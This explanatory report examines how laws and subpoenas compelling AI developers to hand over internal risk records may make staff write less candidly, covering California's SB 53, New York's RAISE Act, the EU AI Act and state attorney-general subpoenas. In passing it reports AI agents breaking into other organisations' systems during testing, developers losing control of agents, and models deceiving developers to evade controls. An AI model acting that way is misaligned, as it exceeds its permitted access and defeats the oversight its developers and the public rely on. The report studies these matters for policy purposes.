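# Compelled disclosure of AI developers' internal risk records and its effect on candid documentation

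## What are internal risk records, and who might read them?

An internal risk record is any document in which a company's staff describe, estimate or argue about the risks of its systems. Developers of advanced AI models produce these records constantly, including test results, lists of known hazards, and emails about whether a model is ready for release. Staff usually write them for colleagues. Compelled disclosure is the use of legal power to make the company give these documents to someone outside it.

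In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced several such demands. In July, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, Alabama's attorney general ordered OpenAI to produce its documents about the intrusion. The order, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), also covers employees' complaints about the safety of model testing and the names of those who complained. California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued the company in November.

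Compelled disclosure can reveal what a company knew, but it may also change what its staff write. An engineer who expects her email to be read out in court may choose blander words or phone instead. This is usually called a chilling effect, in which people write or speak less candidly because they fear how others will later use their words. How strong the fear is likely to be depends a good deal on the kind of document and who can obtain it.

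### Four kinds of record

A **red-team report** describes the results of an attempt to make a system fail or cause harm. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke trace the method from Cold War exercises through computer security to AI in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. Testers, who may be employees or an outside firm, feed the model structured series of inputs, such as a flood of content, malicious code or a cleverly worded request, and note what gets through. The developer uses their report to decide which safeguards to add, and the results may also affect whether it releases the model. A candid report states what the testers got the model to do, how long it took them and which safeguard failed. Red teaming also produces many other records when done properly, since the testers write to each other and document their steps.

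The **risk register** is a running list of identified risks. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, contains a template with a row for each risk. The columns include a description, the estimated likelihood and impact, the planned response and its cost, the "risk owner" who answers for it, and the current status. Specialists fill in the register so that executives can decide where to direct money and attention. Candour here mostly means giving honest numbers. A row showing a high likelihood, a modest cost of repair and no progress for a year would embarrass its owner. Because the register is only a summary, NIST suggests backing it with a "risk detail record" that holds the assumptions behind each entry and the names of the people involved. The template comes from cybersecurity, but nothing in it is specific to that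 field.

Engineers and security staff keep the **incident log**, a dated record of failures and near misses, to decide whether something needs repair, investigation or a halt. The log is useful only if people record events before knowing whether they matter. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report any worrying behaviour by a model during internal use, catastrophic or not, and set the threshold for inclusion "deliberately low" to catch early warnings. This advice concerns reports to regulators, but a developer can report only what somebody has noted. A good log will therefore contain many entries that came to nothing, and a careful company's log may be longer than a careless company's.

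**Board minutes** record what executives told the directors and what the directors decided. A company secretary or lawyer normally drafts them and the board approves them, so they tend to be the most guarded of the four. Candid minutes would include a director's objection or an option the board rejected.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes how such material reaches its leaders. Staff compile a Capabilities Report containing test results and any observations that should affect how others interpret them. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the remaining risk and notable limitations of the information. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose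 other conditions. OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company commits to documenting the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning.

That text dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirms that the company was still assessing models under the framework in September.

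### Handing over, reporting and record-keeping

The word "disclosure" covers obligations that work quite differently, and a law may impose one without the others.

A company may have to hand over records that already exist, usually under a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or give testimony. The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena to OpenAI defines "document" to include drafts and annotated copies, and treats every version that differs in any way as a separate document. If OpenAI has no document on a point, it need only say so in its response. The subpoena also requires OpenAI to write some new material, such as a detailed description of the safety measures around the tests that led to the intrusion. Because OpenAI would write that description after the event and for an investigator, it would have little in common with the notes its engineers made at the time.

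A company may have to **file a prepared report**, meaning a document written for a regulator or the public. California, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to submit periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes these non-public filings from public ones such as system cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside a model. Both are prepared reports. Developers acknowledge a gap between such documents and their internal practice. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements. It added that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go further than the law.

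Finally, a company may have to **create and keep records**. Investigators routinely require companies to keep them. The Alabama Attorney General told OpenAI not to destroy anything relevant and, for any document that no longer exists, to identify who destroyed it, when, how and why. An order like that doesn't require anyone to create records. OpenAI's promise to document the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning amounts to a rule about creating them, but the company made the rule for itself and can change it.

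If a law only requires companies to hand over the records they have, a company can comply by keeping none. A law that only requires reports prepared for the regulator lets the regulator see only what the company wrote for it.

### The readers, and how a document moves between them

Outside the company, the possible readers are regulators, opposing parties in lawsuits, the press and the public. A regulator may receive documents through a subpoena, a routine filing or voluntary disclosure. An opposing party gets them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. Courts have accepted that discovery can extend beyond formal reports to the prompts people type into AI tools and the answers they get back, according to National Law Review's *Litigation Minute- Generative AI Data, Attorney-Client Privilege, and the Work-Product Doctrine*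 (2026). An engineer who discusses her worries with a chatbot may therefore be creating a record too.

The main exception is attorney-client privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so an opponent's lawyer can still question an employee under oath about a flaw she knows of only from a privileged report. A company can also lose the privilege, which lawyers call waiver, usually by showing the document to an outsider. Eichen and colleagues warn that deliberately showing test results to a regulator can count as waiver, and that the waiver may extend to related documents the regulator never saw. Showing a regulator a document, or even a summary of one, can therefore give private plaintiffs access to privileged material.

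Information can also reach the public more directly, when an investigating authority puts what a company told it into a court filing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the November lawsuit, alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit was in the news on 16 November, including in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). A complaint contains one side's allegations, and "lost control" may cover anything from a trivial lapse to a serious one. The same office questioned the company and later sued it. Unless some rule prevents an office from doing both, a company has to consider both roles when it answers questions.

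### One message

In a hypothetical case, a researcher writes to six colleagues a week before a release: "The safeguards are too weak for this. Two of us got round them in an afternoon and the monitoring missed it. I'd hold the launch." The next morning a colleague replies that the team has closed one of two gaps and that the other looks hard to exploit, and the launch goes ahead on time.

To the colleagues the message is a claim to check. The researcher may be right, or she may have tested an old build.

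A regulator would treat her complaint as a lead and ask who answered her, whether the person who approved the release knew about that afternoon, and whether the Safeguards Report mentions it. The reply would be as useful to the regulator as the complaint.

A lawyer whose client was later harmed by the model will treat the message as evidence that the developer knew about the flaw. Eichen and colleagues expect opponents to look for signs of such knowledge, especially if the developer cannot show that it acted on its testers' findings. The lawyer will quote the first sentence and leave the developer to bring up the reply. A journalist might well do the same for lack of space.

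Public readers include customers, who learn something about whether to rely on the product, and people who want to misuse it, who learn that there is a gap in the monitoring. Delaney and colleagues see a similar danger in details of a developer's defences against its own insiders, and recommend that developers send these to regulators in a separate confidential annex.

The Alabama Attorney General asked OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and to produce the documents. If the researcher had complained about the tests at a company under such an order, the company would have to name her, so she has a personal stake in disclosure too.

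The company could avoid having such a message in three ways.

She could **avoid writing the problem down** and tell colleagues in person instead. There would then be no record to hand over, although a lawyer could still ask her under oath what she said. But a colleague who was away that day would never hear of the problem, and neither would next year's team.

She could soften it to "Further work on monitoring may be worthwhile." That sentence would be of little use as evidence in court, but nobody would delay a launch because of it either. Since an order like Alabama's covers every draft, she would have to soften the wording before typing anything.

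Or she could **send it to a lawyer** as a request for legal advice, hoping that privilege will cover it. Law firms offer to organise risk work this way. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) promotes a method of adversarial testing built around legal and compliance risks. Eichen and colleagues advise developers to run legal testing apart from ordinary testing, share the results only with employees who need them to deal with the legal risks, and tell regulators and the public as little as possible about the findings. They also caution that courts do not treat routine business work as privileged just because a lawyer took part. Even a successful claim may not hide the document's existence. The Alabama Attorney General, for example, required a list of every withheld document with its date, subject, author and recipients. Keeping the record privileged also means that fewer engineers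 read about the problem.

An employee may tone down a first draft because it was wrong, and a company may consult lawyers because it needs legal advice about its products. An outsider would have great difficulty telling these innocent cases from evasive ones.

### Why a regulator wants the internal record as well

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework, in an unreleased model named Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion only the night before. The statement was unusually prompt, but a regulator might want to know more than its conclusion: whether the experts agreed, whether anyone had thought the threshold passed weeks earlier, and which responses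 the leadership considered and rejected. The internal record would contain any such doubts, dissent and rejected options.

The same holds for release decisions. OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise what it publishes. If the Safety Advisory Group advised against a release and the leadership overruled it, the group's advice and reasoning would be on file under the company's policy, but an outsider reading the published version might never learn of the disagreement.

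A better-prepared report would narrow the gap. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own safety conclusions, state their uncertainty and explain any evidence they leave out. A developer that followed this advice in the invented case would have to address the afternoon when two researchers got past the safeguards. But the developer would still choose which counterargument counts as strongest, and a regulator can check that choice only against what people wrote at the time.

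The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, OpenAI handed over only material it had written for readers outside the company.

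## What can authorities demand from AI developers today, and how are the documents protected?

As of December 2026, California and the EU have laws in force that cover developers of advanced AI, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers to publish some documents about catastrophic risk and to send others to the state in confidence. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes most of its wording from SB 53. The EU's AI Act gives more power to its regulator, the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act.

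Both state laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must do most of the paperwork. The AI Act covers all providers of general-purpose models and places extra duties on providers of the most advanced ones, which it calls models "with systemic risk".

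The table compares the three on the points that matter most to someone deciding what to write down. "No provision" means the text does not address the point, so the general law governs it.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach internal records or only prepared reports? | Only prepared reports, though protected employees may pass on internal information | Only prepared reports, though the state may add requirements by regulation | Both: the Commission may request any information it needs to assess compliance |
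| Who receives the documents? | The Office of Emergency Services; the Attorney General for whistleblower reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass them to other government bodies | The Commission's AI Office and any independent experts the Commission appoints |
| Are they exempt from public-records requests? | Yes | Yes for incident reports; doubtful wording for summaries of internal-use risk | No express exemption, but the Commission must protect confidential business information |
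| May they be used as evidence against the firm? | No provision | No provision | Yes, by the Commission to prove an infringement; no provision on private lawsuits |
| Does handing them over waive privilege? | No provision | No provision | No provision |

### California

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading its developer's control. The office must limit access to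 the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessment.

A developer that made no assessments would probably break the law, because its published safety framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, and it can face a penalty for not following the framework. But the company largely decides how much its staff write down, and the law does not require an assessment to record who disagreed with it.

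The only explicit record-keeping rule concerns redactions. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule covers what the company cut from a finished document, but not testers' notes or earlier drafts.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On the state's reporting form, they must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The definition is so narrow that most entries in a good incident log would never reach the state. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers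 that determine its behaviour) and loss of control, but in both cases only if somebody is killed or hurt. It also covers catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. A break-in at another company that injured nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably be reportable only if it fit the deception category.

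The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation for failing to file, failing to report an incident or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. To prove that a summary was misleading, the Attorney General would normally need the assessment behind it, and would have to get it by subpoena or, once a suit had begun, through discovery. The developer might also want to produce that assessment, because SB 53 excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and notes from the time are good evidence of both.

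Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot use that act to get the state's copy. The exemption does not cover the developer's own copy, which an opposing party in a lawsuit can still seek in discovery. SB 53 also states that it does not limit any rights or remedies under existing law. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the public will get annual reports with the information anonymized and aggregated.

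The whistleblower provisions give the state a way to learn what the summaries leave out. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee may report information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if she has reasonable cause to believe it reveals a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The developer may not retaliate against her or use a contract to stop her. If she shows that her disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The researcher in the hypothetical case, who wanted to hold the launch, could in principle tell the Attorney General about her message if the danger was great enough. The provisions would not protect her if she took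 it to the press.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. They must give anyone who raises a concern monthly updates, and share the disclosures and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director whom the employee accuses. This will create new and quite sensitive internal risk records, which SB 53 does not make privileged.

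### New York

New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act before it took effect, bringing it much closer to California's law. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The legislature's codified text lists the whole article as effective on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to file anything under it.

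As in California, developers that redact their published documents must keep the unredacted versions for five years. They will also send summaries of internal-use risk every three months unless they agree on another schedule with the state, whereas in California the developer sets the alternative itself. The summaries will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

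Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. Internal messages could therefore show whether a report was late. If an engineer described the facts to her manager in a message on a Monday and the company reported the incident the following Monday, her message would be the obvious evidence that the company had missed the deadline.

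The new office may pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, who can sue for penalties. A developer should therefore assume that enforcement lawyers may read its summaries. The law rules out private lawsuits for breaches of the act, but it does not stop someone harmed by a model from suing on other grounds and asking for the same documents.

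New York's exemption from public-records requests appears to contain a drafting error. It covers reports of internal-use assessments filed under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The equivalent cross-reference in California's law is correct, and the New York drafters seem to have moved the duty without updating the reference. A court would probably still read the exemption as the legislature intended, particularly because the act requires confidential submission and separately exempts any report that the office sends to another agency. But until a court or the legislature settles the point, a lawyer could not safely promise a client that the summaries are exempt.

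The amended act has no counterpart to California's whistleblower chapter, but it does let the office write regulations, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) also notes. The office may consider further reporting requirements, including information after a critical incident. It could try to use this power to ask for a fuller account of what went wrong, and possibly some of the records behind it.

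### What the European Commission can ask for

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act already requires a provider to draw up, as well as "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing whether the provider complies. The article makes no exception for emails, drafts or minutes. The Commission could request an internal red-team report if the report bore on compliance, for example by showing that the provider knew of a serious risk it had not dealt with.

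A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. *Article 101* caps these at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or breaks the Act's substantive rules. A company would therefore risk a fine if it sent only the polished version of a damaging report when the request had asked for the original.

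The Commission can also evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, either to assess compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. Before asking for access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows the Commission to ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

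Evaluations make the Commission less dependent on what a company chose to write. If a company reports that a safeguard is strong, an evaluator can try to break it. But testing a model in October will not reveal that two engineers broke the safeguard in June, or how their manager responded. The Commission can learn that only from the company's records or the people involved.

### Confidentiality and evidence in the EU

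*Article 78* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, obliges the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. They may still exchange information with other authorities and issue warnings. The Commission may also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

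These rules protect commercial secrets better than they protect embarrassing opinions. A description of how a safeguard works is clearly confidential business information, but an email complaining that the safeguard is useless might not be. Article 78 also does not expressly exempt documents from public-access requests, so the Commission would presumably have to decide such a request under the EU's general rules on access to its documents.

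Under the Implementing Regulation, once the Commission opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, it may require a company to mark what it considers confidential, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Even if the claim is sound, the Commission may disclose the information if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company at least a week to object.

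A company's records may also reach a competitor's advisers. A developer facing a fine has a right to see the Commission's file, which may include documents from other companies. The unredacted versions normally go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not show them to their client. They may use the documents only in those proceedings or in related ones about the AI Act. This use limit binds the advisers but does not protect the company that wrote the documents from the Commission. The regulation's rules on access to the file expressly leave the Commission free to use and disclose information "necessary to prove an infringement".

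The Commission generally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each request for documents restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if there is a court case. A candid message could therefore still matter long after its author has left the company.

Neither the articles on requests and confidentiality nor the Implementing Regulation mentions legal privilege. Article 91 mentions lawyers only to say that they may answer for a client, who remains responsible for the answer. Whether a provider could withhold legal advice would depend on the EU's general case law, which protects in-house lawyers less than US law does. The effect on privilege in the United States is also uncertain. Any American developer that sent privileged test results to Brussels would face the risk of waiver that Eichen and colleagues warn about, since nothing in the EU texts could bind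 an American court.

### Model Reports and records under the Code of Practice

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance in other ways. But the European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed.

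BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another law firm's guide, explains that before placing a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report on how it identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks. Signatories also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such a breach is reportable even if nobody is hurt, so the five-day rule could cover events that fall outside the Californian definition. Signatories prepare both the Model Report and the incident reports for the authorities.

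The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* refers providers of systemic-risk models to Measure 10.1 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* for their additional documentation. Under that measure, signatories keep an up-to-date description of the model, their evaluations and the results, and the safeguards in place. They retain this documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. They also track the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show the AI Office they followed the Code.

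This comes closer to a duty to create internal records than anything in the two state laws. A signatory that ran an evaluation and wrote nothing down would be breaking its commitment, and the AI Office could ask to see its records. Still, a record of decisions need not include rejected arguments. A company could log that its leadership approved a release on a given date and attach the results, without mentioning that a researcher wanted to wait.

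### Enforcement since August

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the office's new powers began in August, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The European Commission described informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its "first tool of choice". These would continue after August, and the formal powers would be available where dialogue was not sufficient. The Commission had already been receiving information through these dialogues for a year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes August as the point when the office went from engaging with providers to being able to compel them.

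The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their duties to assess and reduce risk. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish trade site TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty.

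In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had received requests about incidents in which their agents got into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, states that the AI Office sent the requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests may have been part of the August round or separate letters. It is not public whether the office asked for internal documents or for written answers. The difference matters because written answers would give it another set of prepared reports.

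The legal basis for these requests is open to dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are also doubtful about how far the powers extend. The OpenAI agents were running on unreleased models, and a request under Article 91 must serve to assess compliance with the Act, so a company could argue that the Commission has no right to records about a model the Act does not yet cover. The Commission's spokesman publicly insisted in September that the Act was fully in force and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

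### Subpoenas from state attorneys general

Most state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, can demand documents from an AI developer while investigating a possible breach of state law, commonly consumer-protection law, even before filing a lawsuit. This power does not depend on an AI law, and the revenue thresholds, computing thresholds and incident definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not limit it.

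An investigative subpoena mainly covers records that already exist. Alabama's order to OpenAI demands drafts and employees' complaints, which goes well beyond what the Office of Emergency Services can request under SB 53. The attorney general also chooses the subject, although the company can negotiate over the scope or ask a court to narrow it.

The people who read the documents are usually deciding whether to sue, and may use what they find as evidence. California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI before suing it, and also receives whistleblower reports and enforces SB 53. States have different rules on public access to investigation files, and the usual rules on privilege and waiver apply.

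Investigators can also use a summary filed under a reporting law to decide which internal documents to subpoena. Suppose a developer files a summary in New York under the RAISE Act, and it mentions that an internal assessment found "some limitations" in the developer's monitoring. The new office forwards the summary to the Attorney General, who subpoenas the assessment, which the Act did not give the state, and finds that staff had called the monitoring useless.

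No federal statute gives a US agency a routine right to AI developers' risk assessments, though several bills would create one. Federal authorities instead rely on general powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can demand documents in an investigation and order companies to file special reports, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. Both state laws would let developers meet their incident-reporting duties through equivalent future federal rules, if the state approves them, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

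## Why might a duty to disclose make firms write less?

A red-team report can save a company money on repairs and retesting, and cost it money if an opponent uses it in a lawsuit. For a company weighing the two, a record is worth writing when

V > p × L

Here V is the record's value to the company's own work, p is the probability that a hostile reader obtains it, and L is the added loss it causes if that happens.

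L covers only the damage that the record adds. A developer whose AI system injures someone will probably face a lawsuit whatever its staff wrote, and it may lose. The record adds damage if it leads to a larger award, a worse settlement or a fine that the authorities could not otherwise have justified. L can be negative, because some records help the defence. Discovery reaches most relevant documents once a case begins, so p is mainly the chance of a lawsuit or investigation over the subject of the record.

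### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer's testers find a gap in its monitoring. A candid report would be worth $200,000 to the company in faster repairs and avoided retesting. A plaintiff has a 5% chance of obtaining the report, which would add $2 million to what the company pays. The expected cost is therefore $100,000, leaving the company with an expected net gain of $100,000 from having the report written.

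The testers could also write a bland report. It would be worth only $60,000 because engineers would learn less from it, but it would add just $200,000 to the loss in court. The net gain is $50,000, so the candid report is the better choice.

The table adds one rule at a time. First, a regulator reads every report in confidence. Answering its questions about the candid version costs $40,000 in staff time, while the bland version prompts none. Next, the regulator starts to publish the reports, and the chance that a plaintiff will use them rises to 50%. Finally, the law imposes a $1 million fine for having no report, and the company has a 30% chance of getting caught if it doesn't have one.

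| Rule (each row adds to the one above) | Candid report | Bland report | No report | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court access only | +$100,000 | +$50,000 | $0 | Candid |
| Confidential access for a regulator | +$60,000 | +$50,000 | $0 | Candid |
| Public release | −$840,000 | −$40,000 | $0 | None |
| Fine for having no report | −$840,000 | −$40,000 | −$300,000 | Bland |

Giving the regulator access to the records reduces the advantage of candour but doesn't remove it. If the records are published, writing nothing becomes the company's cheapest option. Fining the company for writing nothing leads it to write reports again, but only bland ones. To make candour the cheapest option under publication, the law would also have to punish bland reports, with an expected penalty of more than $800,000 each. If the fine were $1 million, inspectors would need to catch over 80% of bland reports,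 which is unrealistic because evasive wording is so hard to prove.

If the chance of a lawsuit rises and nothing else changes, the company in the first row switches from candid to bland reports at about 8% and stops writing them at 30%. Different figures would change these thresholds, but a company will switch to bland reports before it stops writing whenever blandness reduces the legal risk by a larger proportion than it reduces the report's usefulness.

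The example leaves out two important facts. First, V and L tend to rise together, since a report of a grave hazard is both the most useful kind and the most damaging in court. Second, individual employees usually write the reports. An engineer gets little of the benefit of her report but may have to defend it under oath, so she may choose bland wording when her employer would prefer candour.

### What mock jurors did with a risk analysis

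In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether documenting a safety decision increases the punishment for it. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service a written case about a car company. The company had decided against a $40 million change to a vehicle's electrical system, or $400 per vehicle, that would have prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. After reading standard jury instructions, each participant decided whether, and how much, to add in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

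Different groups read different descriptions of how the company had reached its decision. In some, the company had compared the cost of the change, $4 million per life saved, with a monetary value for each life. In a follow-up study with 206 people, published in *Punitive Damages* (2002), Viscusi tried other ways of presenting the analysis. The figures below come from his later account, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

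| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the compensation figure | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer's analysis that the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
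| Sequel: analysis presented as part of a useful safety programme | 76% | $1 million |

Most participants wanted to punish the company even without an analysis, and the analysis mainly affected the amount. In the first study, it added $2.5 million or $9 million to the median award, the kind of loss that L stands for. Awards were higher still when the analysis used the regulator's own, higher value for a life, $3 million. Viscusi suggests that participants treated that figure as a starting point that their award had to exceed.

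The comparison is imperfect because participants in the no-analysis group read that the company "did not believe" the risk would be significant, whereas a company that had analyzed the risk knew to expect ten deaths. Participants may have been punishing the company for what it knew rather than for writing the analysis, and the law often treats knowingly taking a risk as worse. The distinction hardly matters to a company deciding what to write, since the document proves what the company knew.

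In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun disputes Viscusi's explanation more than his results. Viscusi attributed the awards partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was more predictable than it was. MacCoun points out that every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight alone would not explain why the groups differed. Participants may have thought it wrong to trade lives against money. He also cautions that such simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it would be in a real trial, where jurors deliberate.

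Real verdicts offer weaker evidence of the same effect. In 1997 a South Carolina jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a child's death in a minivan. Chrysler had judged that a stronger door latch, at 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling, was not worth the cost. But Viscusi reports that in a case against Ford that also involved a cost-benefit analysis, a court overturned the punitive damages because the design matched what the safety regulator had found acceptable. An analysis existed in all of Viscusi's cases, so they cannot show how the same juries would have treated a company without one.

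### SolarWinds

A regulator can be a hostile reader too. In December 2020 the public learned that attackers had compromised a product made by the software company SolarWinds. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what US companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. It was the SEC's first lawsuit over allegedly deficient cybersecurity disclosures and the first of its kind against a security chief, according to Paul, Weiss (2024), a law firm that filed a brief in the case for former government officials.

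The SEC relied heavily on internal records, including Brown's presentations to executives, staff messages about departures from the company's security policies, and self-assessments against a voluntary NIST framework. It argued that SolarWinds had described its security more favorably to investors and customers than its staff had described it to each other.

On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He let only the claims about the "Security Statement" on the company's website proceed, as Prager and Sarlitto explain in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). The statement made specific claims about strong access controls and passwords, which internal messages, audits and assessments undermined, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC SolarWinds Case Mostly Dismissed by SDNY Court* (2024). The judge rejected the allegations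 based on vaguer statements that the company prioritised security. He also rejected a claim that the company's disclosure controls were deficient because it had misclassified two incidents, on the grounds that "errors happen without systemic deficiencies", as quoted in White & Case's *Judge Rejects SEC’s Aggressive Approach to Cybersecurity Enforcement* (2024).

The internal records therefore did the most damage where they contradicted a specific public claim. A company can reduce that risk by correcting the claim, without changing how its staff write. But companies may also become more guarded in their internal writing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised clients to think about their internal communications as well as their public statements.

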